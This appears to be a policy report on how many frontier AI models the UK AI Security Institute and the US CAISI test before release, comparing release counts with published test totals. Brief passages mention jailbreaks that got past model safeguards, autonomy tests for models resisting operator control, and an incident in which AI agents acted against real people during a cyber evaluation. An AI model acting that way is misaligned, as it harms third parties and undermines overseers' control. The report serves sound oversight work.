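# How many frontier AI models governments test before release, and whether they could test them all

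## Who tests AI models for governments, and what a test is

Public bodies test the most capable AI systems for abilities that could endanger people, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. These systems, called frontier models, are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a holiday, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will manage to do with it.

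Developers do much of this testing themselves, but in a pre-deployment test, an outside body tests the model, or a near-final version of it, before customers or the public get access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run such tests for their governments on models from several leading developers. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

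### The UK institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, with consequences for jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government had few people who could check such claims. In June 2023 its science department had only one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

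The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as a temporary team, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Ministers made it a permanent institute on 2 November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the world's first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. At the same summit, 11 countries and the main developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety testing. By spring 2024, AISI had tested its first frontier model before release.

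The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted the name to reflect risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the work itself would not change, although the original plan had included bias and misinformation among the risks to explore, according to UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute had instructions to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

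In July 2026 a new government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. AISI's job is still to inform, and its current mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

### The US institute

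CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that has focused on measurement science for more than a century. In CAISI's first agreements with developers, signed in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

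The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre industry's main government contact for testing. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers, focus on "demonstrable risks" and assess foreign systems, including for back doors. It was also to guard against what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

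The centre was renamed again in 2026, giving it a third name. President Trump said in late September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The federal government had adopted the new term by mid-November, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report keeps the name CAISI, which the centre had when it made its most important recent agreements.

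On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, which brings the total to five developers. The announcements of 2024 and May 2026 do not name Meta, which had joined the Bletchley agreement, or any Chinese company.

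### What the testers look for

Both institutes test whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. The worry in each case is that a model could supply a scarce skill. When two British ministers warned businesses about AI cyber threats in April 2026, they explained that serious cyberattacks have long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models are becoming able to do the work that once needed such people, beginning with finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Chemical and biological weapons are similar, except that the attacker also has to succeed in a laboratory, where written advice is of limited help.

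AISI also tests autonomy, meaning how much a model can do over many steps without a person directing it. The concern in cyber and weapons tests is misuse by people, but autonomy tests also cover the risk that the model itself might act against its operators' wishes or resist their control. CAISI's published mandate names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus and does not mention autonomy, so the two countries' tests of the same model may not cover the same risks. The institutes do work together, though, having signed an agreement in April 2024 and run several joint exercises by that November.

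### The kinds of test

Ilott and Leung, AISI's leaders at the time, described most of the main methods in *Our First Year*, a November 2024 post. They insisted that no single method is "the" test. A full examination of a model combines several.

The quickest test is an automated question set. Software sends the model hundreds of questions and scores the answers, which gives a rough measure of the model's knowledge. AISI wrote software for this, called Inspect, and released it for free; other governments and some developers now use it. A question set is easy to repeat on each new model, so it is good for comparisons, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a determined person works with the model for a week.

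Expert red-teaming is meant to supply some of that missing realism. Testers have specialists, such as people who know how an attacker would acquire a pathogen, work through a scenario with the model. The specialists can follow up a vague answer, notice a subtle error or change their approach, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But their time is much scarcer than computer time.

To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers can build a simulated computer network and have the model attack it. A real intrusion takes several steps, such as finding a way in, stealing a password, moving to another machine, and reaching the target server. A model that can describe every step may still fail partway through. Testers can see how far it gets without putting real systems at risk.

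To attempt this, the model has to work as an agent, which means that testers connect it to software that lets it run commands and see the results. Poor software can make a capable model look weak. AISI was working on this software by early 2024, and it said in its progress report that May that its agents ranked among the top three entries on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

Governments also test a model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors that stop it from helping with harmful requests. A "jailbreak" is a wording or other trick that gets past them. In April 2024 AISI tried jailbreaks on several models already on the market and found that even basic ones worked. These results need to be read alongside those of the capability tests, because dangerous knowledge poses a different problem when a model's safeguards are strong than when they are weak. Developers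 frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

The last method, the human uplift study, measures whether access to an AI model makes people better at tasks that could contribute to harm. Researchers recruit ordinary users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, for a study that Ilott and Leung compare to a randomised controlled trial. This method comes closest to showing whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, which is what a minister would want to know. A model could answer every exam question in virology and still be little use to a beginner who does not know what to ask. But these studies need volunteers, supervision and time.

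### Before release and after it

An institute can test a released model by paying for access, much as any customer could. AISI's April 2024 exercise used publicly available models. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Governments can use tests like these to learn how capable the most advanced models are, without making an agreement with anyone.

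Tests done after launch cannot influence the release. Before launch, a developer that learns of a serious weakness can strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets access or delay the release. A government that learns of a new capability can warn the people who defend hospitals and power grids. After launch, the developer of a closed model still has some of these options. It keeps the model on its own servers and rents out access, so it can add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. A late test of a closed model is therefore less useful than an early one, but still worth doing.

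Most of that second chance disappears with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, so a safeguard that the developer improves later will protect only those who choose to install it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the UK parliament, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. The minister for AI said in October that, with capable models openly available, no country can be "an isolated island" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

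On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Testing a new closed model therefore also gives early warning of what open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, may be able to do within about half a year. Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, but many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, and neither institute has announced an agreement with them for access before release.

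### What a test does not do

A government test is not an approval. Ilott and Leung write that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of any particular model. This makes sense because testers can show that a model is able to break into a network by getting it to do so, but if they fail, somebody with more time or better tools may succeed. AISI also keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material, so a model with no published result may still have been tested.

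Neither institute can block a release by its own authority. AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The parliamentary committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. In November 2024 the government was planning to put AISI on a statutory footing, but two years later the committee still counted the lack of legal powers over access and deployment among its ten gaps. The arrangement depends on goodwill, and developers are not always free to grant access. In autumn 2026 AISI lost early access for 17 days after the White House intervened. CAISI's formal position is similar. Its mandate refers to voluntary agreements, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the 2024 memoranda were not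 legally binding. Both institutes can report their findings to the developer and to their own governments, which may have powers that the institutes lack.

### Coverage and the gap

Testing is useful only for the models that institutes reach in time. Coverage is the share of releases that an institute tested before launch. Releases include both new frontier models and major updates, which are new versions that differ enough from the old ones to make earlier test results unreliable. If developers release ten in a year and an institute tests four of them before launch, its coverage is 40 percent and the gap is the other six. The institute may have had access to some of those six but no team free, which is a staffing or funding problem that more people and money would fix. The gap is structural where the developer never offered the model, or offered it two days before launch, because it would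 remain even with more people and money. The question is how large the gap is today and how much of it a bigger budget could close.

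## Counting frontier model releases

Calculating the share of frontier models that governments test requires a count of the year's releases, but there is no agreed rule for which models to include. Between December 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released either 11 models or 35, depending on the rule. Some counts include every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Others include models whose abilities are close to the best available, or models that developers present as their flagships.

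### Counting by training compute

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a framework that the Biden administration issued in its last days set a threshold of 10^26. Compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

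Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. It classes only nine of its estimates as high-precision, and ten as speculative. Where developers published too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch couldn't rule them out. Three of the 33 generate video, and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, so a count based on compute can include models that aren't general-purpose or haven't been released.

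The count's omissions are a more serious problem for testers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only a new training run as a new model. It therefore treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That training turned an ordinary chatbot model into one that reasons through problems step by step, so a test of V3 would have been a poor guide to R1. The count also omits smaller versions of models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which Epoch thinks all fell below 10^25 FLOP.

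Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. (In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of all training compute.) Finally, they ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as the share used by the single largest model. Their results are cumulative, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

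| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch's later counts fit the forecast but hardly test it. The simulation gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted 33 models, already just above the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year. Adding all 22 uncertain models gives 55, which is still within the range. Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, so the forecasts for the end of 2025 and for 2026 remain unchecked. In May 2025, Epoch itself projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

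Checking is also getting harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing power grows, unlike one that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expected about 15 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with little change between 2025 and 2028. Their range for 2026 was wide, from 6 to 29.

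### Counting by capability

A capability rule is closer to what governments care about, but it requires choosing a measure and a cut-off. One popular measure is the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers and each model gets a score like a chess rating. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model led in March 2026 with a score of 1,503. xAI's best model was 8 points behind, Google's 9, OpenAI's 22, Alibaba's 54 and DeepSeek's 79.

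Under the standard chess rating formula, a model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Anthropic's model would win about 53 percent of votes against OpenAI's and about 61 percent against DeepSeek's. A cut-off of 25 points would admit four developers and a cut-off of 80 would admit all six, and either seems defensible. Votes on chat answers are also weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

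Counting only the models that beat every earlier one avoids the cut-off. Epoch AI has used this rule in studies of whether progress is speeding up. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) cites an analysis in which the average gap between the latest few record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later. By July 2026 it had risen to 28 days, or about 13 records a year. But this rule leaves out models that tie the record, which can be just as dangerous as the one that set it.

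All capability rules are also hard to apply before release, because an institute has to ask for access before it knows how capable the model is. It must rely on what the developer tells it or on guesses from earlier models. Capability rules are good at including capable but cheaper models that a count of flagships would miss. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 as a less expensive model than its top one, Claude Fable 5.1, and said that Opus 5.5 performed at the same level on most work.

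### Counting by the developer's label

The easiest way to count frontier model releases is to read developers' announcements. Epoch has also used a version of this method, counting mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and excluding minor variants. Anyone can repeat such a count without a laboratory, but the result depends on which models developers decide to give a new number.

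In October 2024 Anthropic upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 without changing its name and, on the same day, released tools that let the new version operate a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record both changes, but a list of model names would miss them. Conversely, in June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected customers, which are identical except for their safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch. They therefore count as one release when testing what the model can do, but as two when testing safeguards.

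Many changes to models are released without a name. OpenAI offers developers "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, with more to come "regularly". On 25 September the company fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at interpreting images, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. An institute that had tested either model's use of a computer, which depends on reading the screen, would have had the same reason to repeat its tests.

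New tools can matter as much as new training. On 9 October Anthropic began letting agents in its managed service write programs that run many other agents in phases and combine their results. The underlying models had not changed, but customers could now give them larger jobs. A change like this isn't a release under any of the three rules, so every count of releases understates how often a test might go out of date.

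### What others have counted

The best-known annual figure comes from Stanford HAI, which used Epoch's data as of 12 February 2026 to count 95 notable models in 2025, down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. Epoch includes a model if it advances the state of the art, is widely cited, has historical significance, costs a lot to train or has many users. The list is a selection that includes academic and specialised models, and Epoch keeps adding older models. The research chapter of Stanford's report gives 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, but a Stanford HAI web page gives 59 and 35.

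The apparent decline is therefore weak evidence that developers are slowing down. The company-level data are more reliable. Stanford counts seven notable models from Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic's release notes list seven launches that year, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Stanford counts 19 for OpenAI, 12 for Google, 11 for Alibaba and five for xAI.

Lists made from announcements show a steep rise. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers and found 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Keenable used a tracker of ten developers' releases, which held 223 entries by 1 September 2026. Its headline finding is that releases sped up from one every 17 days to one every four, or from about 21 a year to about 91. It could confirm that 61 of the 223 (27 percent) were open-weight.

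### A dated count

A workable definition of a release is a named language model, or a named new version of one, that customers can use for the first time, even if only approved organisations get access. This includes specialised versions for security research or biology, which are among the most relevant to government testers. It excludes models that only make images or handle speech, and also settings and aliases, such as OpenAI's "Pro" models, which the company now sells as a mode of its ordinary models.

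The community website endoflife.date, which tracks software versions, lists 43 OpenAI models released between 11 December 2025 and 19 November 2026. Excluding 18 models for images, speech or transcription and five Pro versions or chat aliases leaves 20. OpenAI's changelog adds two models for biology research, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Rosalind, for a total of 22. This is a minimum, because endoflife.date leaves out previews and models available only in ChatGPT.

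Anthropic's consumer *Release notes* and its platform notes together list 12 launches. Neither includes Claude Mythos Preview, which went to a small group of organisations in early April and brings the total to 13. Each pair of Fable and Mythos models counts as one release here, and counting them separately would make the total 16. Fable 5 was suspended on 12 June and returned on 1 July, but its return does not count as a new release because it was the same model.

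In the table, the number after each model is the day of the month, and † marks a release that became its developer's most capable general-purpose model.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2† (11), GPT-5.2-Codex (18) | none |
| January 2026 | none | none |
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) | Opus 4.6† (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) |
| March | GPT-5.3 Chat (3), GPT-5.4† (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) | none |
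| April | GPT-5.5† (23) | Mythos Preview† (early April), Opus 4.7 (16) |
| May | none | Opus 4.8 (28) |
| June | none | Fable 5 / Mythos 5† (9), Sonnet 5 (30) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol†, Terra and Luna (9) | Opus 5 (24) |
| August | GPT-5.6 Cyber (7) | none |
| September | GPT-6 Astra† (3), GPT-Rosalind (8), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1† (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) |
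| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26), GPT-6 Rosalind (30) | Haiku 5.5 (7) |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber (5), GPT-6.2 Astra† and GPT-6.2 Sol (17) | Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2† (9) |

The narrow total counts only new flagships and comes to 11, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. It excludes Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Mythos Preview, a more capable model, was already in use outside Anthropic. The middle total adds point versions and siblings and comes to 35. Neither developer released an open-weight model in these twelve months, so their wide total is also 35.

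The same rules give much smaller numbers for 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, GPT-4o mini in July, o1-preview and o1-mini in September, and the full o1 in December. Anthropic released the three Claude 3 models in March, Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June, an upgraded version in October, and Claude Haiku 3.5 in November. That is 11 releases, six of them new flagships.

Releases from the other eight developers are harder to count, because the available lists are secondary and use different rules. These developers are Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Keenable's list allows a rough estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 90 of its 223 releases, or 40 percent. If they kept that share over the past year, when they made 35 releases, all ten developers together made about 87. That is close to the 91 a year implied by one release every four days. Excluding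 the 27 percent that are open-weight leaves about 65, of which about 20 are flagships if the proportion is the same as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Rule | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, Dec 2025 – Nov 2026 | Ten developers, Dec 2025 – Nov 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: new flagships | 6 | 11 | about 20 |
| Middle: plus point versions and siblings | 11 | 35 | about 65 |
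| Wide: plus open-weight models | 11 | 35 | about 90 |

The last column could easily be wrong by a quarter. Keenable's ten developers include Mistral, a French company with 32 releases on the list, and the shares come from several years of data, not just the last. Some of the open-weight models are also too small to be near the frontier, unlike Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of 16 June or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro of 23 October. The narrow figure is the least certain. Segreto's 23 flagships in six months would make 46 a year, but only five of the releases marked † fall in that half-year. Segreto's other five developers may have released 18 flagships between them, but more likely he defines a flagship more loosely.

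The right number of models to measure coverage against is somewhere between the narrow and middle totals, plus the strongest open-weight models. The narrow total leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and both of OpenAI's cyber models, which a security agency would surely want to examine. The middle total includes GPT-5.4 nano, which is so small that few would object if nobody tested it. Forecasts based on compute are a poor substitute for either total. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide in 2026. That is fewer models than just two companies released in twelve months.

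### Shorter gaps and bigger clusters

Individual developers now release flagship models more often. OpenAI released a new one every 103 days on average in 2024 and every 68 days over the past year. Anthropic's average fell from about 116 days to 69.

Most of the growth came from models other than flagships. OpenAI and Anthropic together released nearly twice as many flagships as in 2024, while their other releases rose from five to 24. Counting all models, the average gap between launch dates fell from 69 days to 21 at OpenAI and from about 82 to 23 at Anthropic.

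Other developers may not be speeding up. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggested in June 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic were visibly shipping faster. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked this against release dates and found two labs accelerating and three not. If that pattern has held, extrapolating from OpenAI and Anthropic to all ten developers overstates the total number of releases.

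Releases are also unevenly spaced. Thirty-five in a year averages about one every ten days, but neither company released anything between 18 December and 5 February. September 2026 had eight releases, five of them between the 22nd and the 29th. This is partly because developers release models in families. OpenAI launched all three GPT-5.6 models on one day, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days. Rivals also launch at around the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February and again on 22 September, and released their latest flagships eight days apart in November.

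These clusters make any annual count sensitive to its starting date. If the twelve months had begun on 12 November 2025, the count would have included five more releases, all made in less than two weeks: GPT-5.1, three of its coding versions and Claude Opus 4.5. Because of the clusters, an institute with enough staff to test an average month's releases would also have fallen behind in September.

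## Counting the models governments have tested

AISI and CAISI have reported only running totals of the tests they have done since they began. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Yearly rates are easy to calculate from these totals, but it is much harder to tell how many of the tests took place before a release, or how many different models they covered.

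### The official totals

Ilott and Leung reported in November 2024 that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year. By 18 December 2025 the total had passed 30, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That means a total of at least 31, so AISI evaluated at least 15 more models in about 13 months, or about 14 a year.

That looks like a slight slowdown from the first year, but the second figure is only a minimum. AISI would probably have mentioned it if the total had reached 40, so the total was most likely between 31 and 39. That would mean the institute tested 15 to 23 more models, or about 14 to 21 a year. The institute's director put the total under the heading "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). If the heading refers to 2025 alone, AISI tested at least 17 models that year, and the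 total was probably 33 or more.

When NIST announced CAISI's newest agreements with developers on 5 May 2026, it said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. CAISI signed its first agreements with developers about 20 months earlier, in August 2024, so it averaged at least two evaluations a month, or 24 a year. Counting from November 2024, when it published a joint test with AISI, raises the average to about 28 a year.

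| Institute and period | Official figure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2023 – November 2024 | 16 models | 16 models a year |
| AISI, November 2024 – December 2025 | 16 models rising to more than 30 | about 14 to 21 models a year |
| CAISI, August 2024 – May 2026 | more than 40 evaluations | at least 24 evaluations a year |

The institutes have since published tests that raise both minimums a little. AISI's blog describes work in 2026 on seven models that did not exist when AISI gave its last total: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AISI had therefore tested at least 38 models by the end of September 2026. Seven models in nine months is well below its earlier rate, but this counts only the tests it chose to write about. CAISI has published three more assessments since May, bringing its minimum to 44 evaluations.

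AISI's testing slowed in late summer. In August it reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation activity, after tightening controls on internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. The pause covered nearly all of September, when OpenAI and Anthropic made eight releases. Other work continued, including a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, so AISI did not necessarily miss those models altogether. But a rate calculated from 2026 would understate what AISI can do in a normal year.

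If every test had covered a different model before its launch, AISI's rate of 14 to 21 models a year would have been enough for all 11 flagships that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the year to November 2026, and perhaps for the 20 or so from all ten leading developers. It would have covered only 40 to 60 percent of the two companies' 35 releases, and at most a third of the roughly 65 closed releases from all ten. CAISI's 24 evaluations would have covered about 69 percent of the 35 and 37 percent of the 65. Both institutes may have sped up since these totals, but the totals make it possible that they tested every flagship and unlikely that they tested every other release.

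### Why the totals overstate tests before release

The supposition is too generous, first because some of the tests came after release. AISI's total combines tests that developers arranged with AISI and tests of models already on the market. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute regularly evaluates publicly available models to get "a snapshot of the frontier". The 30-plus models also include open-source ones "where relevant", according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI has not said how the total divides between the two kinds of test.

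CAISI's announcement is easier to misread. It mentions assessments both before and after release, then gives the total as more than 40 "such evaluations". A reader could think all of these took place before release, but the wording also covers tests of models already available to the public, and CAISI has certainly done some of those. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in the month the model came out, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. It also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

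The two institutes also count different things. AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, and one model can have several evaluations. CAISI might test a model's cyber skills and its knowledge of biology separately, or test an early version and then the finished one. In March 2026 AISI described running seven models through two simulated computer networks. Any of those models that AISI had already tested would add nothing to a count of models, but each could add one or two to a count of evaluations. One evaluation can also cover several models. CAISI published a single evaluation of "several leading models" from DeepSeek, which might count as one evaluation or as several.

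Suppose, for example, that a quarter of CAISI's 40 evaluations were of models already released, and that it evaluated each of the others twice, once for cyber and once for biology. The remaining 30 evaluations would then have covered 15 unreleased models in 20 months, or nine a year. That is well under half the headline rate, and nothing CAISI has published rules it out.

Adding the British and American totals to get "more than 70 models tested" would be wrong even if both institutes used the same unit, because some models presumably appear in both totals. The institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. They have also tested some of the same models separately, including GLM-5.2.

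Some tested models may also never be released, because the developer might abandon them or keep them for internal use. The unreleased models that CAISI tested could have been released a week after the announcement, or never. Tests of models that are never released can be very useful to a government that wants warning of what is coming, but they do not raise coverage.

These ambiguities would matter less if the institutes published a list of tests with dates. AISI says that until December 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends in two years of testing, and techUK describes the results in it as aggregated. Aggregating results is a sensible way to show how quickly AI is improving without revealing developers' secrets or instructions for an attack. But it does not show which models AISI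 tested, or whether each test was early enough to affect a release.

### The halt to CAISI's public assessments

The American record became harder to follow in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The order also told their agencies to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Tests under this process could be missing from CAISI's total even if CAISI updates it.

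Eight days later, news broke that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributed this to an account based on multiple people familiar with the matter. Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that its public reports helped other researchers, and that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

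Yet CAISI published another assessment within three weeks of the letter. It covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI finished the work on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The third assessment covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. CAISI published it on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

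All three models are Chinese, which mostly explains how these reports could appear despite the reported halt. Either the instruction only ever applied to American models, or officials relaxed it for Chinese ones in July. The public evidence fits both. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but this is too broad, because the article dates from November, seven weeks after the GLM-5.3 assessment. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes recent guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on how to measure the uplift a model gives its users.

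CAISI may also have narrowed what it publishes about Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about reports that CAISI had dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research both and publish "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

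The halt made less difference to the count of tests before release than one might expect. In NIST's list, every assessment of a particular model after the joint test of o1 in December 2024 is of a Chinese model. CAISI had evidently been testing American models for a year and a half before the reported instruction without publishing separate reports on them. Some of its results for American models still appear as comparisons. For example, the GLM-5.2 assessment found that model about as capable as GPT-5.2 overall and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks.

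The White House has also not released its voluntary framework for future tests of frontier models, which it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the number of tests the government runs with the number it planned.

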